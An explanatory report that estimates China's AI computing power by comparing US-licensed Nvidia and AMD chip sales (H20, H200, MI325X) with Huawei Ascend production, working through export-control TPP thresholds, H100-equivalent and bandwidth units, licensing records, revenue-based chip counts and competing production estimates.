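# Estimating Chinese AI compute: licensed Nvidia sales compared with domestic chip production

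## Chips, units and the basic calculation

Chinese companies that want to train or run large AI models in China can legally buy chips from two kinds of seller. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market, and its smaller rival AMD may sell them certain chips under US export licences. Chinese designers, led by a wide margin by Huawei with its Ascend line, sell chips that are increasingly made in Chinese factories. Neither group publishes full counts, so analysts who compare the computing power of licensed sales with that of domestic production have to estimate both from scattered evidence, and their estimates sometimes differ several-fold. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about the number of chips, and a good part of the rest comes from the units analysts use to add up chips that are good at different things.

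The United States has barred sales of its strongest AI chips to China since October 2022. Until the end of 2025, the best chip Nvidia could sell there was the H20, which it had deliberately weakened to stay under the control thresholds. On 8 December 2025, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the far stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the policy legal force on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials would review applications for chips of the H200's class case by case instead of presuming refusal. The government then granted licences, but Nvidia seems to have delivered far fewer chips than were approved, and in November 2026 it said it had stopped shipping. Part of the reason for the December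 decision was a worry that Huawei was catching up, and that the controls were therefore costing Nvidia sales without holding China back. McGuire replied in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a defence of the controls for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei was falling further behind. A short calculation can test either claim, but most of the possible mistakes lie in how its terms are defined.

### From parts to a count

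People in the industry use the word "chip" for both a single piece of silicon and the finished device. An AI chip, or accelerator, is the finished package, which counts as one unit whatever it contains. Inside are one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Next to them is the memory, which in most leading chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory dies. The logic dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, and the step that joins them all is called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the thousands of short wires in this arrangement can carry far more data than the connections on an ordinary circuit board. A single logic die can't be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who need more computing power than one die can provide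 have to put several in one package.

The number of logic dies and memory stacks varies by chip. An H200 uses one logic die and six HBM stacks, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress. Huawei's main product of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two identical logic dies and eight memory stacks, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper by Huawei engineers. A million Ascend dies can therefore make at most 500,000 910Cs, so counting each die as a chip would at least double the estimate of China's output.

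Every estimate of computing power then rests on the same product:

compute = number of chips × performance per chip

For chips already sold, the first factor comes from licences, revenue or shipments. For chips that a country has yet to make, analysts have to work it out from the parts, and the scarcest part decides:

number of chips = the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (working memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the packaging lines can assemble), less the packages that fail

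An estimate for 2025 by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which McGuire cites, shows how much memory supply can limit production. Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million logic dies that year, enough for 750,000 two-die packages, but SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because HBM was short. At eight stacks each, that many chips use 1.6 to 2.4 million stacks. Another 800,000 stacks would have allowed Huawei to make up to 100,000 more chips, while extra dies would not have increased output. An estimate based on production at SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, can therefore be several times higher than one based on memory supply, even when both use accurate figures.

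The cap applies to each design separately, which matters for Huawei's newer chips. The company is making two versions of its Ascend 950 from the same logic die: the 950PR, with cheaper memory, and the 950DT, with faster memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the keynote in which Huawei published its chip roadmap, Xu (2025) called both kinds of memory HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR instead uses something close to LPDDR, a slower and more plentiful type of memory, because the chip's bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. If that's right, a shortage of HBM doesn't limit 950PR production, and total Ascend output can be well above what the HBM supply alone would allow. Epoch AI's inference is reasonable, but it depends partly on a photograph of uncertain origin.

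### Arithmetic speed, TPP and the H100-equivalent

The second factor, performance per chip, can be measured in operations per second, usually in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS). But a chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Circuits for shorter numbers are simpler and pack more densely, so the same silicon can do more operations per second, but with larger rounding errors. For the H200, Lenovo Press lists 990 TFLOPS at FP16 and 1,979 at FP8, almost exactly double.

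US export law deals with this by multiplying the speed by the number of bits. The result is total processing performance, or TPP, and its definition stands in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, each of the form D = A × B + C. Manufacturers count each step as two operations in their datasheets, so "2 × MacTOPS" is the speed they advertise. For the H200, the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at FP8 and 990 × 16 = 15,840 at FP16. Both are about 15,800, and the difference is due to rounding. Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* reports that analysts at Bernstein Research also put the figure at 15,832.

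If a chip has different TPP values in different formats, the highest one counts. The calculation must use the chip's "dense" speed. Nvidia's recent chips also have a "sparse" mode, which doubles the advertised speed by skipping multiplications by zero when the zeros in a model fall in a regular pattern. NVIDIA's product page lists the H200's FP8 speed as 3,958 TFLOPS, which is the sparse figure. Multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 31,664, which would wrongly exclude the H200 from the January 2026 policy. That policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The dense speed gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, well within the limit. The H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the thresholds in the 2023 rule.

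TPP values are awkward to read, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by that of one Nvidia H100, the 2022 chip used to train many of the best-known AI systems. The H100 datasheet that Cisco hosts lists sparse speeds of 3,958 TFLOPS at FP8 and 1,979 at FP16. The dense baselines are half those, or 1,979 and 989. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but better memory, so it counts as one H100e.

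| Chip | TPP | Dense speed (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100e by arithmetic | H100-equivalent by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 296 (FP8) | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1,979 (FP8) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,500–12,800 | 781–800 (FP16) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.79–0.81 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,000 (FP8) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.51 | 0.48 |
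| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 1,000 (FP8) | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.51 | 1.19 |

The 910C's speed is given as a range because sources differ slightly. Xu said a system of 384 of these chips delivers up to 300 PFLOPS, or about 781 TFLOPS each, while Bernstein's TPP of 12,800 implies 800 TFLOPS. IFP puts the H200 about 32% ahead of the 910C, which implies a TPP nearer 12,000 for the 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the memory figures for the 910C and 950PR in a table. The entries for the two 950s are Huawei's announced specifications, but Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to carry only 96 GB of memory, at the same bandwidth.

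Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million chips: 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT and 430,000 of the 910C. Using the table's values of about 0.51 H100e for each 950PR or 950DT and about 0.79 for each 910C, that comes to roughly 880,000 H100e. For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100e in the same year. On these estimates, Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute in H100e.

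### Where the number formats mislead

The 910C supports FP16 and an 8-bit integer format, INT8, but has no FP8 hardware, so there is no FP8 speed to divide by 1,979. Epoch AI instead divides the chip's FP16 speed by the H100's FP16 speed, which gives its entry of about 0.8. Whether this is fair depends on the work. For a developer who trains in FP8 on an H100 and would have to use FP16 on a 910C, the fair ratio is 800 ÷ 1,979, or 0.4. The higher figure is easier to defend for running a finished model, because *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes doing this in INT8 on the 910C and reports efficiency comparable to FP8 hardware. The paper comes from the chip's manufacturer, but using INT8 this way is not unusual.

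McGuire also argues that Huawei's 2026 chips are less powerful than its 2025 chip. This is true in TPP, where the 950 has 8,000 and the 910C has 12,800. But in FP8 training, the 950's 1,000 TFLOPS would beat the 800 that the 910C reaches at FP16, and Xu presented the new chips as stronger partly because of the formats they add. By Epoch AI's figures, the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and the 950 has two of about 400, so the area fell by 40% while TPP fell by 37%, and TPP per square millimetre stayed about the same. McGuire suggests that the drop could mean Chinese factories are struggling. They may well be, but the specifications show that Huawei chose a smaller chip.

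FP4 causes a different distortion. If halving the bits exactly doubles a chip's speed, its TPP is the same in every format. This is true of the Ascend 950, where 1,000 × 8 and 2,000 × 4 both equal 8,000. On Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200's, the speed more than doubles. According to the server specifications in IFP, the B300 does 4,500 TFLOPS at FP8 and 13,500 at FP4, three times as many. That gives a TPP of 36,000 at FP8 and 54,000 at FP4, and the law uses the higher value. The B300 therefore equals 2.3 H200s for someone who computes in FP8, but 3.4 by the official measure. The higher figure is meaningful only if developers can do their arithmetic in FP4. In December 2025, IFP's industry contacts knew of no company that trained models in a way that used this extra speed. FP4 helps more when models answer users, but older chips can get part of that gain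 too. An H200 can store a model's weights in 4 bits, which halves the data it has to fetch, and still compute in FP8.

The choice of number format can more than double a headline result. IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The low end counts Blackwell chips at their FP8 speed and the high end at their FP4 speed. Format also matters when comparing individual chips. Huawei's advertised 2 PFLOPS for the 950 is an FP4 figure, while the H200's 1,979 TFLOPS is FP8, so it would be wrong to treat the chips as equal. At FP8, the 950 is about half as fast as the H200.

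### A million H20s in two units

All of these units measure arithmetic, but arithmetic isn't the limit for much AI work. A language model answers in two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, doing many operations for every byte it fetches from memory. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's weights again, along with stored results from the text so far. Suppose a single user is running a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. An H20, at 4.0 TB/s, can read those 70 GB about 57 times a second, so it can write at most about 57 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* puts the H200's bandwidth at 4.8 TB/s, 43% higher than the H100's, which implies about 3.35 TB/s for the H100. The H100 can therefore write at most about 48 tokens a second, even though it can do nearly seven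 times as much arithmetic as the H20.

For this reason some analysts also count in bandwidth-equivalents, a chip's memory bandwidth divided by the H100's. By arithmetic, an H20 is worth 296 ÷ 1,979, or 0.15 of an H100, so a million H20s come to about 150,000 H100e. By bandwidth, each is worth 4.0 ÷ 3.35, or 1.19, so the same million come to about 1.2 million bandwidth-equivalents. The two totals differ eightfold because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance to comply with a rule limiting it, but left the memory fast.

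The choice of unit also changes how Nvidia's chips rank against Chinese ones. One 910C equals more than five H20s by arithmetic but less than one by bandwidth. Using the last column of the table, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 converts to about 1.15 million H100e by bandwidth. A million H20s would therefore match Huawei's whole estimated output for the year by bandwidth, but equal only about a sixth of it by arithmetic. The H200 is less sensitive to the unit, since a million of them make 1.0 million H100e by arithmetic and 1.4 million by bandwidth. Counting only the Ascends that Chinese-made HBM could supply in 2026, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at nearly 200 times Huawei's by arithmetic and 71 times by bandwidth.

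The right unit depends on how the chip is used. A data centre usually groups requests into batches, reads the weights once and applies them to every request, so a larger batch needs more arithmetic for the same amount of reading. With one-byte weights and two operations per weight for each user, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at a batch of about 37 (296 ÷ 4.0 ÷ 2), and an H100 at about 295. The bandwidth count describes the H20 well below 37 and the arithmetic count does above 295. Between them, the H20's value relative to an H100 shifts gradually from the first count to the second. This calculation leaves out the stored results for each user's text, which grow with the batch and keep long conversations dependent on bandwidth at larger batch sizes. Training and prefill are mostly limited by arithmetic. Both counts are maximums taken from specification sheets. How much of either a buyer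 gets depends on software and networking, and is usually less on Ascend chips than on Nvidia's.

### A year's output and the installed base

Some published figures measure a flow, the chips a company makes or sells in a year, and others measure a stock, the chips in place on a given date. IFP's ratio of 21 to 49 compares flows, because it covers only chips made in 2026. It doesn't measure how much computing power the two countries had at the start of that year.

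IFP also estimated how many Nvidia chips were installed worldwide at the end of 2025. For the H100, the H200 and a variant called the H800, it counted 900,000 chips through 2023, 2.5 million in 2024 and 160,000 in 2025, for a total of 3.56 million. At 1,979 TFLOPS each, they supply 7.05 zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is a billion TFLOPS). Another 1.46 million H20s, at 296 TFLOPS each, supply 0.43 zettaFLOPS. The H20s therefore make up 29% of the chips in that generation but supply only 6% of its computing power. IFP assumes that nearly every chip Nvidia produced was installed and that none have been retired, so the total is probably somewhat high.

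A one-off purchase of a million H200s, all delivered in a single year, adds a million H100e to that year's flow and nothing to the next year's, but the chips stay in the stock for as long as they run. IFP finds that developers have kept using past generations of chips to train leading models for about four years. The stock also depends on whether one counts chips when they are licensed, shipped, delivered or put into use. A chip licensed by the US government may never ship, and a delivered chip may sit in a warehouse or run in a data centre outside mainland China.

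Factory capacity figures also have to be converted into annual output. Analysts usually give capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of silicon discs a plant begins to process, and often quote the rate at the end of the year. A line that grows evenly from 5,000 to 30,000 a month starts about 210,000 wafers over the year, but multiplying the final rate by twelve gives 360,000. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so accelerators finished in one calendar year come from wafers started between the previous August and that July. Because China's industry is expanding quickly from a small base, skipping these two corrections can roughly double the estimate.

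## Licences, revenue and deliveries of Nvidia chips

Official and company records show fairly well how many chips the US government has licensed for China and how much Nvidia has earned from them. There are only press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources, about how many chips Chinese officials then let into the mainland, and there is almost no information about how many are in use. These gaps matter a great deal for the H200 but made little difference for the H20, because in 2024 Nvidia could sell it without a licence and China let it in.

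### H20 sales in 2024 and 2025

SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's H20 sales at about one million chips in 2024. For 2025, IFP worked backwards from revenue, dividing $5.25 billion of H20 sales by a price of $11,500 per chip:

$5.25 billion ÷ $11,500 ≈ 457,000 chips

That is the source of the usual figure of about 460,000. The two years together make up the 1.46 million H20s in IFP's count of installed chips. Those H20s come to about 220,000 H100 equivalents in computing performance and 1.7 million in memory bandwidth.

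The price is the least certain input in this calculation because buyers negotiate it privately. The same revenue would correspond to 525,000 H20s at $10,000 per chip, or 404,000 at $13,000. That error is tolerable for this estimate, since the difference of 121,000 chips is only 18,000 H100e. The method also counts every H20 in the revenue figure, wherever the buyer installed it.

Nvidia's sales to China had largely stopped by the end of 2025. The H20 now needed a US export licence, which officials had granted only for limited quantities. According to IFP, Chinese regulators had also banned imports of the chip.

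### The volume limit on H200s

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, attached a volume limit to its January 2026 policy. An exporter has to certify that it will stay within it:

total shipments of a product to China and Macau ≤ 50% × total shipments of that product to US customers for use in the United States

The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users, and that the buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips go first to the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff, and then to China. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for chips shipped to China from any other country. US officials can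 therefore, in principle, count every licensed chip when it enters the United States and again when it leaves, but they haven't published either count.

Nvidia doesn't publish its H200 sales, so outsiders have to estimate the limit too. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP assumes that roughly half were H200s, because large shipments of that chip began only around the third quarter of 2024, and that 75% of them went to the United States:

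about 2.1 million H200s × 75% × 50% ≈ 787,500

Applying the same steps to an estimated 79,200 sales of AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, gives a limit of about 29,600. Together, the limits total 817,000 chips. Because true sales, or the American share of them, may have been higher, IFP concludes that the rule could permit up to about one million chips.

The upper figure is a safety margin, not a forecast. Using the 3.56 million Hopper chips that IFP had counted three months earlier lowers the H200 limit to about 670,000. The other conditions may also restrict sales before that limit is reached. IFP found strong evidence that making new H200s for China would take capacity from American customers. If BIS agreed and strictly enforced the condition against this, only chips already in stock could qualify. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025.

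### Who received the 879,868 approvals

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, has the exact figures from a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 chips on 21 applications since December 2025, out of 3,444,160 requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the same number of approved chips.

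The most useful breakdown is in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), which separates the two sellers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
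| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Sum of these | 272,000 | 300,000 | 572,000 |
| Remaining approvals | split not reported | split not reported | 307,868 |
| All approvals | 272,000 to 579,868 | 300,000 to 607,868 | 879,868 |

The range in the last row comes from assigning all the remaining chips first to one seller and then to the other. Nvidia therefore had approval for at most about 580,000 chips by May, and counting all 879,868 as H200s overstates the number of H200s by at least half. The split between sellers matters less for total computing power. The MI325X falls under the policy's TPP limit of 21,000, so each one equals at most 1.33 H100e, and the approved chips total at most about 1.1 million H100e.

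The AMD column shows far more chips than IFP expected. The total of 879,868 is within IFP's range of 817,000 to one million, but IFP expected almost all of these chips to be H200s and only about 29,600 to be MI325Xs. To ship 300,000 MI325Xs to China within the volume limit, AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 to American customers, more than seven times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world. That estimate may be far too low. If it isn't, AMD could not have shipped about nine in ten of its approved chips within the limit.

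Seven of the nine quantities in the table are 75,000, which looks more like an official limit per licence than a measure of what each company wanted. The requests aren't a reliable measure of demand either. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying Bloomberg, says that Alibaba received 75,000 chips of 950,000 requested and that Tencent received all it asked for. But J News Network mentions a December 2025 application by Nvidia to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Both could be true if Nvidia later withdrew or reduced that application, in which case the 3.4 million may count some demand more than once.

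EconoTimes reports that the BIS tables list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". That was their status on 11 May, six months before the committee published the tables, so the tables don't show what happened afterwards. BIS also continued to issue licences. In July, Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, reported an approval for the telecoms company ZTE, so the approved total had probably grown by the time the tables were published.

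Even specialists sometimes confuse approved sales with deliveries. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes McGuire as saying after the release that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies the Pentagon classes as Chinese military companies. The percentage is right for approvals, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,868 approved chips, or 31%. The records don't show what share of the chips actually sent went to these companies.

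### Deliveries and Chinese import approvals

In May 2026, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026), about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. By then Beijing was restricting sales more than Washington was, partly because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on US technology. In early July it began to ease its restrictions slightly. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to tell the government how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. That would be less than a quarter of what BIS had approved.

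Few chips were delivered at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House committee in July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, also called deliveries negligible in mid-July.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the two companies had each received 10,000 H200s. China granted these approvals case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that, under the approvals, most of each company's American allowance, which it put at up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. That figure doesn't match the 75,000 Nvidia chips per company in the May tables. Later licences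 might explain the difference, or James's sources may have rounded.

Reuters had heard by November that "several" major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne. If "several" means three to six, the mainland had received 30,000 to 60,000 licensed H200s, or the same number of H100e. This estimate is loose because "several" is vague and 10,000 is a round number. Still, even a total of 200,000 would require 20 companies to have received that many each, and nobody has reported close to 20.

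### Turning $2.4 billion into chips

Nvidia's accounts provide a check that doesn't rely on anonymous sources. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, also quotes her as saying that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no such sales. Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Two days later, when the House records came out, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped the shipments.

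The conversion works as it did for the H20:

chips sold = licensed revenue ÷ average revenue per chip

IFP reported that Chinese buyers had ordered H200s at around $27,000 each, against $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets. A range of $25,000 to $32,000 runs from some discount on the reported Chinese price to the middle of the American prices. The estimate is 96,000 chips at $25,000, about 89,000 at $27,000 and 75,000 at $32,000.

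This count could be too high. Kress referred to "data centre products", which can include boards, networking equipment and complete servers as well as bare chips. If a fifth of the revenue came from these other products, the range would drop to between 60,000 and 77,000. The tariff could also lower the count. If the reported $27,000 excludes it and Nvidia adds the full 25% to its price, each chip brings in $33,750 and the count is about 71,000. The count could instead be too low, because the Hopper family includes the much cheaper H20. Any H20s in the total would raise the number of chips, but would raise the H100e figure only slightly.

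A resale price on the mainland is a poor guide to what Nvidia earns. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a university procurement result from October with two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or more than $60,000 at about seven yuan to the dollar. That price reflects scarce supply, and most of the difference from $27,000 probably goes to middlemen. Dividing the $2.4 billion by it would give fewer than 40,000 chips, which is probably an undercount.

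ServerNews puts the $2.4 billion at 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which implies a total of about $109 billion, and says the share was about 1% the quarter before. If total data-centre revenue was similar in that earlier quarter, Nvidia had already sold about $1 billion of H200s, or 31,000 to 40,000 chips, which brings the estimate for both quarters to roughly 106,000 to 136,000. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's "very few" in July, unless Nvidia was already selling chips that stayed outside the mainland. The 1% is also heavily rounded, so the estimate for the earlier quarter could easily be off by a third or more.

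The estimate also depends on which revenue figure an analyst uses. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in the same quarter. That is more than $10 billion, over four times the licensed Hopper sales, but it can include other products and equipment that Chinese customers use in other countries. Dividing it by the price of an H200 would give about 400,000 chips, most of which would not be licensed H200s. Any AMD MI325Xs that reached China would be additional to the Nvidia estimate, and there is no comparable figure for them.

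### The stockpile in Hong Kong

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. This number is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because at $27,000 each the chips would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia booked for the quarter.

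Nvidia had enough chips to supply a stockpile of 600,000, but its licences and revenue cast doubt on that figure. It had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and, according to IFP, made roughly 250,000 more by early March. However, its approvals up to May covered at most 580,000 chips, so a stockpile of 600,000, plus the chips that had already reached the mainland, would have needed further licences after that date. BIS did grant some, but according to Inquisitr, Nvidia described its deliveries under the programme as "limited shipments", which would be an odd description of more than half a million chips.

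The revenue gap may arise because Nvidia still owns most of the stockpile. A company normally books a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so the $2.4 billion wouldn't include chips that Nvidia has moved to Hong Kong but not sold. Alternatively, the physical stock may be much smaller than 600,000, and the two sources gave the quantity that buyers had ordered or that Washington had approved. The revenue figure is better evidence of how many chips were sold, since Nvidia is accountable to investors for it, while the 600,000 is a round number from two unnamed people. We can't tell from either figure how many chips entered the mainland.

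If the sales and delivery estimates are both about right, between a fifth and just over half of the licensed H200s that Nvidia had sold by late October were in the mainland. The rest presumably stayed in Hong Kong or went to data centres elsewhere. Chips held in Hong Kong add little computing power, because the city can't supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. If Beijing let them into the mainland, they could quickly add a great deal, because they have already been made.

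There is no public record of what happens to chips after they enter China, and buyers don't announce when they install them. The 30,000 to 60,000 chips delivered are therefore a rough upper limit on how many licensed chips had been installed in mainland China by early November. None of these counts include smuggled H200s or chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

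## Reported counts of Ascend chips

The available counts of Huawei's Ascend chips come from US officials, people who know the company's plans, and market analysts. Most counts for 2025 fall between 200,000 and just over 800,000. They differ partly because the sources disagree about how many chips Huawei made, and partly because they counted different things.

### The Commerce Department's 200,000

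The lowest figure comes from the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that China could produce 200,000 AI chips, and at a House hearing on 12 June 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether this meant Huawei's advanced chips or all Chinese AI chips. According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Kessler replied that the government put Huawei's 2025 production capacity for Ascend chips "at or below 200,000".

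Kessler was therefore giving an upper limit on one company's capacity, but others soon quoted the number less precisely. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) presented it as the number of Ascends Huawei could make. McGuire later wrote that the Commerce Department expected China as a whole to make 200,000 AI chips.

It is also unclear from the reported exchange which Ascend chips Kessler meant. The older 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so 200,000 chips could contain between 200,000 and 400,000 logic dies. The count may or may not have included chips that Huawei assembled from foreign dies. If those chips were excluded, Huawei's total output could have been much higher without contradicting the testimony.

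### Plans for 300,000 and 400,000

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that year, after making 200,000 910Bs in 2024 (cited in TrendForce, 2025). In late September, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, reported that Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year. Huawei was reserving about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects.

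McGuire gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000 chips for 2025, which probably combines these two reports. If so, the higher figure covers both models and the lower one covers only the 910C.

Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei would have up to 1 million dies for the whole Ascend line in 2025. The 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of them, at two dies each. If Huawei made the other 400,000 into 910Bs, it would finish 700,000 chips in all. Mizuho Securities had forecast the same total in May for the 910A, 910B and 910C together, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Bloomberg's sources didn't say what Huawei would do with the remaining dies, and some may have stayed in stock. Still, both figures could be correct for 2025, because 300,000 counts only 910Cs and 700,000 counts all three models.

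### Estimates of about 800,000

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" because SMIC could make more than a million dies a year with only a small part of its advanced capacity. Epoch AI puts 2025 production at 800,000, double the target that its staff members Blablová and Rahman cited in July in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). The market research firm IDC's figure was 812,000, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

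These three estimates are within 2% of each other, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI may have relied partly on SemiAnalysis, whose work is widely used in this field. IDC counts "AI accelerator cards", which it seems to define broadly. It estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, nearly five times the 457,000 H20s that IFP derived from revenue. Other Nvidia products must make up much of the difference, so IDC's Huawei total may also include cards weaker than the 910B.

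Nvidia gave the US government a higher estimate, predicting that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, according to The Wire China, which reviewed the company's report. Nvidia did no new modelling and took its estimates from think tanks, banks and SemiAnalysis. It was asking for permission to sell more chips to China at the time, and a high estimate of Huawei's output helped its case.

Some of these counts are easier to compare in dies, because a 910C has about twice the arithmetic speed of a 910B. Blablová and Rahman list the 910B at 376 TFLOPS in FP16, or 0.38 of an H100, and each of the 910C's two dies is worth about 0.40. The table uses 0.39 H100e per die and assumes that every Ascend in the SemiAnalysis estimate other than the 910Cs has a single die.

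| Source | Count for 2025 | What it covers | Logic dies | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June | up to 200,000 | Ascend production capacity, model not specified | up to 200,000–400,000 | up to 78,000–156,000 |
| Financial Times, February | 400,000 | planned 910Bs and 910Cs | 500,000 | 195,000 |
| Bloomberg, September | 300,000 | 910Cs for customers and for Huawei | 600,000 | 234,000 |
| Bloomberg, September | – | all Ascend dies, including stock | up to 1 million | up to 390,000 |
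| Patel and colleagues, September | 805,000 | estimated shipments, all models | 1.46 million | 570,000 |

Even the estimates that cover the whole Ascend line differ widely. Bloomberg's estimate is 1 million dies, while SemiAnalysis' count implies 1.46 million.

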